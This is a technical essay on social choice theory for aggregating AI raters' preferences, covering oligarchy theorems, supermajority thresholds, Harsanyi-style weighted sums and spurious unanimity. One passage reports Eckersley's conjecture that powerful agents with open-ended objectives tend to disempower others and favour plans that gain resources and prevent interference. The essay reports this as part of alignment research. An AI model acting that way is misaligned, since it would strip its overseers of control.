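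In *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) apply Sen's approach to distributions of welfare. They use a set of evaluation functions to represent people's disagreement about how much inequality matters.

Sen also studied the Pareto extension rule, which keeps the strict preferences of the unanimity relation and treats every other pair as equally good. In the example, A is then as good as C and as good as D, although C is better than D. The joint preference is complete, and its strict part is still transitive, but "equally good" no longer is. Someone who follows this preference could swap C for A and then A for D, each time without loss, and then pay to get C back.

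Weakening transitivity in this way does not get rid of the oligarchy either. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, written in 1969, Gibbard (2014) proved that if the joint preference is complete and its strict part is transitive, Arrow's other conditions again produce an oligarchy. When all its members prefer one option to another, so does the group, and when members have opposite preferences, the result is a tie. Sen's rule is the only one that also satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto.

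Avoiding a dictator even to this extent requires giving up a lot of transitivity. In a semiorder, two options can count as equal because the difference between them is too small to notice, so equality need not be transitive. But *Collective rationality and dictatorship*, by Blair and Pollak, shows that Arrow's conditions still imply a dictator if the joint preference has to be a semiorder.

If nobody is indifferent between any two options, the Pareto extension rule and the unanimity relation leave the same options unbeaten (A, B and C in the example). The choice between the rules matters more for training data. Training a reward model to treat A as tied with both C and D would tend to bring the scores of C and D closer together, although all three raters prefer C to D.

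### Requiring 90 per cent instead

Gibbard called his result a "liberum veto" oligarchy, after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block its business. He thought it a terrible way to run a large group. *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins, 2016) quotes him as writing that if everyone belongs to the oligarchy, decision-making "is paralyzed by the slightest controversy".

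A natural alternative to requiring unanimity is to rank x above y when at least 90 per cent of raters prefer x. With the three original raters, both rules give the same ranking, because any threshold above two thirds requires all three to agree. But if a thousand copies of rater 1 join the panel, the 90 per cent rule gives rater 1's order, A, C, D, B, and rater 2 can no longer block any part of it.

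Such a rule can't produce cycles among m options if it requires a share of raters above (m − 1)/m. Suppose it did produce a cycle, in which x₁ beats x₂, x₂ beats x₃, and so on until the last option beats x₁. The cycle has at most m steps, and at each step fewer than 1/m of the raters fail to prefer the winner. These shares add up to less than 1, so at least one rater prefers the winner at every step. That rater prefers x₁ to x₂, x₂ to x₃, and so on back to x₁, which is impossible for a rater with a transitive ranking.

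The bound is exact. Suppose three raters rank three options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so a rule that requires only two-thirds support produces a cycle. In the same way, m raters with rotated rankings of m options produce a cycle in which (m − 1)/m of them support every step. With eleven options, each step has about 91 per cent support, so the 90 per cent rule fails. As MacIver (2017) points out, no threshold short of unanimity prevents cycles for every number of options. This matters for ranking a language model's answers, because there is no fixed limit on how many it could give to a prompt.

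Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules*, identify exactly which rules satisfy strong Pareto, treat all raters equally and all options equally, and never produce a cycle that includes a strict preference. With m options, such a rule can rank x above y against d dissenters (raters who prefer y) only if supporters and dissenters together number more than md. With five raters, a rule can therefore overrule one dissenter if there are at most four options. When there are at least as many options as raters, it can't overrule anyone, and only the unanimity relation remains.

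In that case, at least one rater still has a full veto even if the rule can treat raters unequally. *Independent, neutral, and monotonic collective choice* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2023) shows this without assuming anonymity or strong Pareto. It still requires that extra support never hurts an option and that the rule sometimes ranks a pair strictly.

These are worst cases. MacIver reports a result by Yves Balasko and Hervé Crès that cycles become very rare with many options once the threshold is above about 54 per cent, if the shares of raters who hold each possible ranking are drawn uniformly at random. This is only partly reassuring, because real raters' opinions are not spread like this and because the rule avoids cycles mainly by leaving pairs unranked. Seven options, for example, have 5,040 possible rankings, and a random draw spreads the raters over them so evenly that the split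 on any given pair has a standard deviation of only about 0.7 percentage points around 50, so hardly any pair reaches 54 per cent.

Transitivity can fail even without cycles. In an example from Bossert and Suzumura, two raters rank three options in the order x, y, z, a third ranks them z, x, y, and a fourth ranks them y, z, x. Three of the four prefer x to y, and three prefer y to z, which is above the safe threshold of two thirds. But the raters split two against two on x and z, so that pair stays unranked. By the oligarchy theorem, something like this has to happen, because a transitive rule that met the other conditions and treated raters equally would give every rater a veto.

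For this reason, a set of utility functions can't in general represent the verdicts of a 90 per cent rule, since such a set always produces a transitive preference. If the verdicts contain no cycles, a single function can still be consistent with all of them, but it must also rank the pairs on which the rule gives no verdict, sometimes against the majority of raters. Suppose eleven raters judge ten answers. Two rank them from x₁ to x₁₀, and each of the other nine starts at a different later answer, continues to x₁₀ and then continues from x₁ through the remaining answers. Ten of the eleven prefer x₁ to x₂, ten prefer x₂ to x₃, and so on. Any function consistent with these verdicts puts x₁ above x₁₀, although nine of the eleven raters prefer x₁₀.

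A 90 per cent rule also leaves many pairs unranked. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List 2003) contrasts symmetrical rules, which require the same large majority for either option, with asymmetrical ones, which favor one side by default. Symmetrical rules avoid that bias but often produce no decision. A panel gains more from replacing unanimity with a 90 per cent rule when more of its disagreements come from a few isolated dissenters.

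Duddy and Piggins suggest recording the share of raters who prefer one option to another. If two of three raters prefer A to B, then "A is better than B" is true to degree 2/3. A dissenter can keep this degree below 1 but can't push it down to 0, so each rater has only a weak veto. If a share p of raters prefers A to B and a share q prefers B to C, then a share of at least p + q − 1 prefers A to C, which guarantees nothing when p and q are both one half. Duddy and Piggins prove that full vetoes would return if positive degrees for the first two comparisons always required a positive degree for the third.

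### From impossibility theorems to AI objectives

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a complete ranking of outcomes as their objective. Eckersley sets Arrow's theorem aside, saying that its constraints may not apply to AI systems, and relies mainly on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about which populations are better than others.

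One of these starts with a population of very happy people and makes four plausible assumptions:

- Making all of them happier and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living does not make the population worse.
- For a suitably large addition, an equal population of the same total size is at least as good, even if its welfare level is only slightly above that of the added people.
- Raising everyone in that equal population a little makes it better.
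- The original very happy population is at least as good as any population in which all lives are barely worth living, including the one just reached.

The last assumption completes a cycle, so no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four. Eckersley suggests leaving some of the comparisons undecided and proves that at least two must be. If only one were undecided, the others would determine it by transitivity.

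He also considers objectives that give a probability that one outcome is better than another. Suppose these probabilities come from a distribution over complete rankings, and k conditions form a cycle. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the conditions, so their probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one condition has a probability of at least 1/k of being violated. This is the same argument as counting dissenters. In the three-rater cycle, k = 3 and one third of the raters dissent at each step, which matches the bound.

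A complete objective is still possible under these results, but it has to violate one of the conditions. Some philosophers accept such a violation, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a system while people disagree about which condition to give up. Leaving two populations unranked also fails a condition that requires one to be at least as good as the other, and he simply counts this as a weaker kind of failure. An agent with an incomplete objective also needs some way to act when it faces options that the objective doesn't rank. Eckersley mentions asking a human, choosing at random and doing nothing, among other possibilities, and considers none of them ideal.

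Eckersley may have dismissed Arrow's theorem too quickly. He attributes the impossibility result partly to the assumption that different people's preferences have no common scale. Raters who only mark the better of two answers don't provide one, so the assumption fits the usual training data quite well. For developers who accept independence and want to treat raters equally, the oligarchy theorem is a more direct argument for incomplete objectives than population ethics is.

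He ends with two unproven conjectures. The first is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others. The second is that agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless those others are likely to threaten a wide range of objectives. This exception may cover most of the cases people worry about. Very different utility functions can all favor plans that gain resources and prevent interference, and the unanimity relation then favors those plans too.

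## Harsanyi's theorem when preferences are incomplete

Arrow's conditions exclude any information about how strong the raters' preferences are. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi reintroduced this information by considering preferences over lotteries. He showed that if the raters and the group all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the group follows every unanimous preference, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the raters' functions. Many economists see this as a strong argument for utilitarianism. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so a group that can't agree on one set can use several, and its preference is then usually incomplete.

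### The theorem

Suppose each rater i has a utility function uᵢ, and the group has a utility function u₀. Pareto indifference requires the group to find two lotteries equally good whenever every rater does. As Danan and colleagues state the theorem, this condition holds exactly when

u₀ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

for some weights w₁ to wₙ and some constant c. The Pareto principle is stronger, because it requires the group to find one lottery at least as good as another whenever every rater does. It holds exactly when the formula works with weights that are all zero or positive.

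Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as Peitler and Schlag note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2024), but later authors found several correct proofs. In outline, Pareto indifference implies that two lotteries with the same expected score for every rater have the same value for the group, so the group's value depends only on the list of expected scores. Mixing two lotteries half and half averages both their expected scores and their group values, so the group's value is a weighted sum of the expected scores plus a constant.

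Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights. In the running example it excludes no group preference, because no two different lotteries leave all three raters indifferent. The group could give every rater a weight of −1 and rank the answers D, B, C, A, which puts D above C even though every rater prefers C to D.

The Pareto principle prevents this. Compare C with a lottery that gives A and B a 25% chance each and D a 50% chance. Raters 1 and 2 score both options at 4, but rater 3 scores the lottery lower than C, at 3.5. Every rater finds C at least as good as the lottery, so the group must too, which requires that rater 3's weight not be negative. Similar comparisons rule out negative weights for the other two raters.

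### Choosing the weights

Let the weights add up to 1. The group then values A at 10w₁ + 7w₃, B at 10w₂ + w₃, C at 4 and D at 3. If the group permits several weightings, it can rank x at least as high as y only if x's value is at least y's under every one of them. The table shows the result for three sets of permitted weights, first with the original scores and then with all of rater 2's scores tripled.

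| Permitted weights | Original scores | Rater 2's scores tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Any | C over D | C over D |
| At least 0.2 for each rater | C over D, A over D | B over C over D, with A unranked |
| Equal | A, C, B, D | B, C, A, D |

If the group permits every weighting, it has to consider those that give one rater all the weight, so the result is the unanimity relation. If each rater must have a weight of at least 0.2, rater 2's weight can be at most 0.6. A is worth least when rater 2 has that maximum, at 0.2 · 10 + 0.2 · 7 = 3.4. That is more than D's 3 but less than C's 4, so the group ranks A over D but can't rank A against C. Raising the minimum further adds one ranking at a time: A over C at about 0.24, B over D at 0.27, A over B at 0.28 and C over B at 0.32. At one third, only equal weights remain and the ranking is complete.

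A minimum weight therefore gives a transitive preference that treats the raters equally but overrides rater 2, who prefers D to A. The oligarchy theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a minimum weight violates that condition by making the comparison of A and D depend on how strong the raters' preferences are.

Restricting the weights requires someone to decide what one rater's point is worth compared with another's. Until then, "equal weights" has no meaning. Tripling rater 2's scores, like doubling them, leaves the unanimity relation unchanged. But under equal weights it moves B from third place to first, and under the 0.2 minimum it removes the verdict on A and D and adds two in favor of B.

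One way to choose them is to rescale each rater's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, and then add. Tripling a rater's scores then has no effect on the totals. In the example the totals become A 2, C 1.3, B 1 and D 0.93, the same order as under equal weights.

Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of this rule from axioms. Both keep the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the strong Pareto principle and equal treatment of individuals, and each relaxes one of Arrow's restrictions on the information a rule may use. They defend relaxing independence of irrelevant alternatives with an example about five kindergarten children, four of whom prefer x to y. Under x, each of the four gets 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth dies of an illness that y would cure. Preferences over other conceivable outcomes can show how much more is at stake for the fifth child, which preferences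 between x and y alone can't.

In one version, the worst and best options are those on the current menu, so the ranking can change with the menu. If A is no longer available, rescaling the scores for the remaining answers gives C 2.14, D 1.42 and B 1. D is now above B, although it was below B when A was available. The other version avoids this by using all conceivable options in a given setting, but someone has to say what those are, which is hard for answers from a language model. Rescaling on the menu also gives a rater who finds all the available answers almost equally good as much influence as one who thinks one of them is a disaster, while rescaling over all conceivable options can give the first rater less.

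### Trade-offs agreed in pairs

The weights could also come from the raters themselves. Baucells and Shapley assume that every coalition, meaning every group of one or more individuals, has a preference. Each individual's preference is complete, but a larger coalition's may have gaps. Under the extended Pareto rule, if two coalitions with no members in common both find p at least as good as q, then so does their combined coalition, and if one of them strictly prefers p, so does the combined coalition.

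Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on a complete joint preference that ranks A and B equally. A gives rater 1 ten more points than B and rater 2 ten fewer, so their points count equally. Suppose raters 2 and 3 also agree on a complete joint preference that ranks A and B equally. A gives rater 3 six more points than B and rater 2 ten fewer, so three of rater 3's points count as much as five of rater 2's. The three raters' weights must therefore be in the ratio 3 : 3 : 5. The group's weighted totals are 65 for A, 44 for C, 35 for B and 33 for D, and its preference is complete.

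Raters 1 and 3 have not compared anything as a pair, but the other two agreements already determine their trade-off. A lottery with a 45% chance of A and a 55% chance of B gives rater 1 half a point more than C and rater 3 three tenths of a point less. Since 3 · 0.5 = 5 · 0.3, raters 1 and 3 must find the lottery as good as C if they have a complete joint preference. If they preferred either one, the three trade-offs would be inconsistent, like exchange rates that let a trader profit by converting money from one currency to the next and back again, and no group preference could satisfy the extended Pareto rule. Baucells and Shapley call this consistency requirement a "no arbitrage" condition.

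In general, n people need only n − 1 pairwise agreements, if the pairs link everyone together. A panel of 1,000 raters has 499,500 pairs, but 999 such agreements are enough.

The result also needs the raters' utility functions to be different enough. Baucells and Shapley assume that, among any three people, nobody's function is a weighted sum of the other two plus a constant, even if the weights can be negative. Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, make a stronger assumption, that for each person there are two lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not. (For rater 3 these are C and the lottery over A, B and D above.) This stronger assumption lets the agreements involve coalitions of any size, as long as the coalitions overlap enough to link everyone.

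This holds because a complete preference fixes the weights within a coalition up to a common factor, and a member shared by two coalitions fixes the factor between them. It can fail without the assumption. Baucells and Samet construct a case with four people in which persons 1 and 2 have a complete joint preference, and so do persons 2, 3 and 4, but all four together do not. The assumption also requires more options than people, so it can't hold for a large panel that judges only a few answers.

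Moderate raters can also make trade-offs inconsistent. The fourth rater from earlier, who scored the answers 5, 5, 4, 3, is exactly halfway between raters 1 and 2. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) has an example that applies to these three raters. Raters 1 and 4 count equally as a pair, and so do raters 4 and 2, but raters 1 and 2 count in the ratio 5 : 3. These trade-offs are inconsistent, yet they satisfy the extended Pareto rule if the three together use 9/16 of rater 1's utility function and 7/16 of rater 2's. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that this can happen only if everyone's utility functions lie on a single line, as they do here. Otherwise the rule gives each person one positive weight that stays the same in every coalition.

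They also show that without the clause about strict preference, and under a further richness condition, people may fall into ranks. A coalition's preferences then depend only on its highest-ranked members.

The hard part in practice is getting pairs of raters to agree on trade-offs. Raters 1 and 2 rank every pair of answers in opposite orders except C and D, and the theorem gives them no reason to accept any particular trade-off. If no pair of raters agrees on a trade-off, the extended Pareto rule is compatible with the unanimity relation, including every comparison it leaves undecided.

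### When the raters are undecided

So far each rater had one utility function. If a rater is undecided about some options, a set of functions represents that rater's preference too. Danan and colleagues extended Harsanyi's theorem to this case in 2015. Under the Pareto principle and a technical condition, every utility function in the group's set has the form

u₀ = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

where no weight is negative and each uᵢ comes from rater i's own set. Different functions in the group's set may use different weights and different choices from the raters' sets. The group's preference can therefore be less complete than the raters' preferences, as in the running example, or more complete. A group of undecided raters could pick one function from each set, add them up and rank everything.

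The proof uses the cones of favourable differences that represent incomplete preferences. Let Kᵢ be rater i's cone and K₀ the group's. The Pareto principle means that any difference in all the raters' cones is also in K₀. Each cone has a dual cone, which contains the utility functions that respect the corresponding preference. A larger cone has a smaller dual, because fewer functions respect all its differences, so the group's dual cone K₀* lies inside the dual of the intersection of the raters' cones. By a standard result in convex analysis, the dual of this intersection consists of all sums of one function from each rater's dual cone, together with the limits of such sums. Since each rater's dual cone consists of multiples of that rater's functions plus constants, and limits of these, every group function is a weighted sum or a limit of weighted sums.

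The technical condition is that the set of weighted sums, with any constants added, is closed, meaning that it contains its limits. Danan and colleagues show why this matters with an example that has four options. Rater 1 gives them the values −1, 1, 0 and 0. Rater 2 is undecided among functions with the values 1, s, t and −1 − s − t, one for each point (s, t) of a disc with radius 1. The group's function has the values 1, −1, 1 and −1.

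Rater 1's first two values add up to 0, as do the group's. Rater 2's add up to 1 + s, which is 0 only if s = −1. But the only point of the disc with s = −1 has t = 0, and then both raters give the third option 0, while the group gives it 1. So no weighted sum equals the group's function. Weighted sums can get arbitrarily close to it as s approaches −1, but only if both raters' weights grow without limit.

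Such cases require an infinite set of functions with a curved boundary, like the disc's. The condition can always be met if each rater's preference can be represented by a finite set of functions. It can also be met if the raters share a sufficiently clear preference about some pair of lotteries. When the raters' own preferences are complete, one pair that they all rank strictly the same way, such as C and D, is enough.

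If the group satisfies only Pareto indifference, negative weights return in a stranger form, because one rater can count both positively and negatively. Danan and colleagues give this example, in which rater 2 is undecided between two functions:

| | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rater 2, first function | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rater 2, second function | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
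| Group | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The group's function equals rater 1's function, plus twice rater 2's first function, minus rater 2's second. It can't be written as a weighted sum of rater 1's function and an average of rater 2's two functions. To match the group's values for y and z, both raters would need a weight of 1, and x would then be worth at most 2, which is less than the group's value for x.

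Even the full Pareto principle allows a rater's weight to depend on which of the rater's functions the group is using. For example, one group function might give a weight of 1/4 to rater 2's first function in the table, and another might give a weight of 3/4 to the second.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, drop continuity as well and allow infinitely many people. They represent a preference by lists of numbers instead of single numbers. In one of their examples, a person can't rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, but prefers two units of either to one of the other, and uses money only to break ties. With finitely many people, the group's preference is again a sum of individual representations if it satisfies four Pareto conditions. Three of these are standard. The fourth says that if one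 person can't compare x and y, the group must not find x at least as good as y, even if everyone else does. None of the four conditions lets one person who disagrees block the group's ranking in this way.

### Views that everyone shares

The 2015 theorem restricts which functions a group may use, but doesn't require it to use any particular ones. Suppose all three raters are torn between the scores of the original raters 1 and 2, so none of them can rank A against B. The Pareto principle still allows the group to keep only rater 1's function and conclude that A is better, even though every member considers that question open and finds rater 2's view plausible.

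Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a second principle to prevent this, which they call the dual of the Pareto principle. If no individual finds p at least as good as q, the group must not do so either. The dual principle also applies when some people prefer policy A to policy B and the rest cannot compare the two. The Pareto principle requires nothing here, because not everyone finds A at least as good as B. But no one finds B at least as good as A, so the dual principle requires that the group not do so either.

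Kurata and Nakamura prove that the dual principle holds exactly when, for any choice of one function from each person's set, the group's set contains some weighted sum of the chosen functions plus a constant. None of the weights can be negative, and at least one must be positive. The theorem assumes that there are two options, such as C and D, that all functions of all individuals rank the same way.

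To prove one direction, suppose nobody finds p at least as good as q. Then each person has some function that ranks q strictly higher. The group's set contains a weighted sum of those functions, which also ranks q strictly higher, so the group doesn't find p at least as good as q. For the other direction, suppose we can choose one function from each person so that the group's set contains no weighted sum of them. A separating hyperplane then gives two lotteries such that every chosen function ranks the first strictly higher, while every group function ranks the second at least as high. The group therefore finds the second at least as good, although no individual does.

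In the torn panel, one combination is rater 1's function three times, and another is rater 2's function three times. The group must therefore keep both functions, up to rescaling. By the Pareto principle, every function the group uses must be a weighted sum of these two, so the group has the same preference as its members. The two principles together always have this effect when everyone has the same set of functions.

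The dual principle protects indecision within individuals but does little to protect disagreement between them. If every rater has a complete preference, there is only one combination of functions, and a group that uses equal weights and ranks everything satisfies both principles. The dual principle therefore gives no reason to prefer the unanimity relation to a weighted sum in the original example. It also works less well when people know what they want but are unsure about the facts. According to Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, it allows only one person's tastes to count in most such cases.

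### One rule for every panel

The theorems for undecided raters concern one panel at a time, but a developer would rather have a rule that works for any panel. *Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) studies rules that take the raters' sets of utility functions and return a group preference. It requires a weaker form of independence of irrelevant alternatives than Arrow's. The group preference between x and y may depend on the values that the raters' functions give to x and y, but not on their values for other options. The rule may therefore use these values and compare them between raters.

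If every rater has a complete preference, such rules exist. Philippe Mongin proved in 1994 that they must add up the raters' utilities with the same fixed weights for every panel, and if the rule treats raters equally, the weights are equal. But if raters may be undecided, no rule satisfies all of these conditions:

1. Pareto indifference.
2. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, in the weaker form.
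3. Completeness of the group's preference.
4. Independence of the group's preference, in the sense of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom about mixtures.
5. Non-triviality, which means that the group doesn't always find all options equally good.

The first step in Danan's proof is that, under the other conditions, the verdict on x and y depends only on how far x is ahead of y according to each rater's functions, and in fact only on the range of these leads. A small case shows why this is fatal. Suppose every rater on some panel is undecided among three utility functions, and there are three pairs of options with these leads:

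| | First function | Second function | Third function |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ahead of y₁ by | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| x₂ ahead of y₂ by | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| x₃ ahead of y₃ by | 3 | 3 | −3 |

In each row the lead ranges from −3 to 3. Exchanging x₁ and y₁ reverses the signs but leaves the same range, so the group must treat the two options alike. By completeness, at least one is as good as the other, so they are equally good. The same holds for the other rows. By independence, an even lottery over x₁, x₂ and x₃ is then exactly as good as an even lottery over y₁, y₂ and y₃. But the first lottery is ahead by (−3 + 3 + 3)/3 = 1 under all three functions.

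The group must therefore find two options equally good whenever everyone puts one ahead of the other by exactly one point, as they do with C and D. Danan extends the argument to every pair of options and every panel, and the result contradicts non-triviality.

The case also shows why adding up the midpoints of the undecided raters' ranges fails as a compromise. The midpoint is 0 in every row but 1 for the average of the rows, so the verdicts on the separate pairs are inconsistent with the verdict on the mixture. Danan finds that the impossibility persists under a still weaker form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1 satisfies.

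One way out is to give up completeness. The rule then has a fixed set W of permitted weights, and the group finds x at least as good as y when

w₁u₁(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) ≥ w₁u₁(y) + … + wₙuₙ(y)

for all weights in W and every choice of functions from the raters' sets. Danan proves that this is the only kind of rule that satisfies the Pareto principle, continuity and the other conditions. If W contains all weights, the result is the unanimity relation. The minimum of 0.2 per rater is a smaller W. Unlike the single-panel theorem, this one doesn't allow a rater's weight to depend on which function the group is using, and it doesn't allow the group to drop any rater's function.

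The other way out is to keep completeness and weaken independence. The group then values each option by the least favourable permitted weighting, and uses each undecided rater's lowest value for that option. In addition to the conditions already mentioned, Danan assumes inequality aversion, which means that an even lottery over two equally good options is never worse than either of them. The values in the example are:

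| Permitted weights | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| At least 0.2 for each rater | 3.4 | 2.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Equal | 5.7 | 3.7 | 4 | 3 |

If the group permits all weights, an option's value is its lowest score. A and B are then equally good, with a value of 0. But a coin toss between them has expected scores of 5, 5 and 4, so its value is 4, the same as C's. This violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options can't be better than both. People have long disputed whether this is a defect. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's theorem on the grounds that tossing a coin can be fairer than giving one person what they want.

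In Danan's view, completeness lets the group decide in every case, and independence keeps its decisions coherent. The group can have some of both by using two preferences in sequence. The first ranks one option at least as good as another only if all permitted weightings do. Where the weightings disagree, the second judges each option by the weighting least favourable to it. Danan shows that both preferences must use the same set W of weightings if two conditions hold. The second preference must never contradict the first, and it must rank y at least as good as x whenever y has the same value for everyone and the first doesn't rank x at least as good as y.

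C and D are options of that kind, since all three raters score C at 4 and D at 3. With a minimum weight of 0.2, the first stage ranks C over D and A over D. It doesn't rank A against C, so the fallback puts C above A, and the full order is C, A, D, B.

A weaker link between the two stages allows the group to be less cautious, by averaging the least and most favourable values in some fixed proportion. With an even split and the same minimum weight, A is worth 5.4, B 4.2, C 4 and D 3, so C falls from first place to third. Danan's axioms permit both orders and don't determine the proportion or the set of weights.

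## When raters disagree about facts as well as values

Every lottery so far has had known probabilities, and Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all raters accept the same ones. But a rater judging a language model's answer often has to guess what will happen if a user follows it. Two raters may both want a patient to recover and still disagree about an answer that recommends a drug, because only one of them expects the drug to work. Raters can also agree about an answer for opposite reasons, and it is then unclear why the group's preference should reflect that agreement.

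### Sets of probabilities

To model beliefs, decision theorists separate states of the world from outcomes. A state specifies the relevant unknown facts, such as whether the drug will work. An act, such as recommending the drug, assigns an outcome to each state. In the standard theory, a person has one utility function u and one probability distribution p over states, and ranks each act f by its expected utility, Σ p(s)u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

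Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986, gave up completeness. His model keeps one utility function but has a closed convex set P of probability distributions. For weak preferences, the formula is

f ≽ g  ⇔  Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)) for every p in P.

Suppose someone values relief at 10, sedation at −10 and no treatment at 0, and thinks the drug has a 40% to 80% chance of bringing relief and will otherwise cause sedation. The drug's expected value is then between −2 and 6, so this person can't rank it against no treatment.

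Bewley wanted to explain why people disagree so often but bet so rarely. In the standard theory, two people who assign different probabilities to an event should be willing to bet with each other. In his model, they bet only if one person's lowest probability for the event is above the other's highest. (He also added a rule for keeping the status quo, which concerns choices rather than preferences.)

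Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, characterized the opposite case, with one probability distribution p and a set U of utility functions:

f ≽ g  ⇔  Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)) for every u in U.

Galaabaatar and Karni (2013), in *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, allowed both kinds of indecision at once:

f ≽ g  ⇔  Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)) for every p in P and every u in U.

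This last formula combines every belief with every utility function, whereas each rater on a panel has a particular belief and a particular set of values. A more general form, which *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) mentions, uses a set M of pairs:

f ≽ g  ⇔  Σ p(s)u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)) for every pair (p, u) in M.

If M contains one pair for each rater, the result is the unanimity relation. Adding pairs that no rater holds, which combine one rater's probabilities with another's utilities, can change the result.

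### Agreement for opposite reasons

Take a new panel of two raters and an answer that recommends a drug. The drug either relieves the patient or sedates them. Rater 1 values relief at 10 and sedation at −10, and thinks relief 80% likely. Rater 2 values relief at −10 and sedation at 10, and thinks sedation 80% likely. Each therefore expects

0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · (−10) = 6,

and both prefer the answer to one that recommends no treatment, which they value at 0.

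If both instead believed that relief had probability p, rater 1 would expect a gain of 20p − 10 and rater 2 a gain of 10 − 20p. These sum to zero, so under any shared belief at most one of them can expect to gain. They agree only because their disagreement about values and their disagreement about facts cancel out.

People can favor the same option while disagreeing about both facts and values. Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997. In his example, all the citizens of a poor country want a proposed bridge to a richer neighbor. Some want their old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to bring a flood of foreign goods and people. The others treasure that way of life and expect only a little extra convenience.

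Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of a duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen each value winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each thinks he has at least an 85% chance of winning, so for him the expected value of fighting is at least 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1, and he prefers to fight. Fighting is worthwhile only for someone whose chance of winning is above 5/6, and two opponents can't both have such a chance.

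Such cases can arise from small differences in belief. Suppose two people put the chance of rain at 60% and 55%, and both expect a spinner to land on green 87% of the time, whatever the weather. The chance of rain together with green is then about 52% for the first person and 48% for the second. Both therefore prefer an act that gives the first person's favorite outcome if it rains and the spinner lands on green, and the second person's favorite otherwise, to the act with those outcomes swapped. Mongin shows that, in the standard framework, there are infinitely many such cases whenever two people have different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

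### Why this matters for the Pareto principle

On Mongin's view, a group needs reasons for its ranking, and the mere fact that people prefer something is not a reason. The group has to rely on the reasons behind their preferences, and these conflict in cases of spurious unanimity. The agreement therefore doesn't count in favor of the drug or the duel, but it doesn't follow that the group should reject the drug or forbid the duel.

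People may be entitled to what they all want, whatever their reasons, but Mongin treats this as a different principle, about who has the authority to decide. That principle can make an election result legitimate even if some voters supported the winner tactically and preferred someone else. But raters are usually not deciding for themselves. Developers use their verdicts as evidence about which answers are good, and the two verdicts on the drug are poor evidence because at least one rater is badly wrong about what it does.

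The earlier arguments for the unanimity relation and for weighted sums all rely on some form of the Pareto principle. They still apply when raters judge outcomes, or lotteries with agreed probabilities, but the principle is doubtful when raters disagree about what an answer will lead to. The unanimity relation ranks the drug higher because it pairs each rater's values only with that rater's own beliefs. The formula that uses every combination of beliefs and values also pairs rater 1's values with rater 2's beliefs, which gives the drug an expected value of −6. It therefore leaves the two answers unranked, but this violates the Pareto principle because both raters prefer the drug.

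The Pareto principle is also a problem for a group that wants a single utility function and a single probability distribution. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979, and Mongin showed in another setting in 1995, that if raters' values are diverse enough, such a group can satisfy the principle only if all raters with a positive weight have the same beliefs.

Suppose rater 1 prefers outcome x to outcome y and everyone else is indifferent. Compare an act that gives x if the drug works and y if it doesn't with a lottery that gives x with a known probability q and y otherwise. The other raters are indifferent between the two, whatever they believe about the drug, so the Pareto principle requires the group to rank them as rater 1 does. If rater 1 has a positive weight, the group also prefers x to y, so it can match rater 1's ranking for every q only if it assigns rater 1's probability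 to the drug's working. By the same argument, if rater 2 has a positive weight, outcomes that matter only to rater 2 require the group to use rater 2's probability. If the two raters assign different probabilities, one of them must therefore get no weight.

Allowing the group a set of probabilities doesn't help by itself. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) prove that if each rater has one precise belief and the group has one utility function, the group must still adopt a single belief that at least one rater holds. The unanimity relation avoids this result only because it never combines the raters' values into one utility function.

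### Restricting the principle to shared beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues apply the Pareto principle only to acts for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If all individuals are indifferent between two such acts, the group must be too. If there are enough events to bet on, this condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions and its probability distribution is a weighted sum of their probability distributions. Further conditions exclude negative weights.

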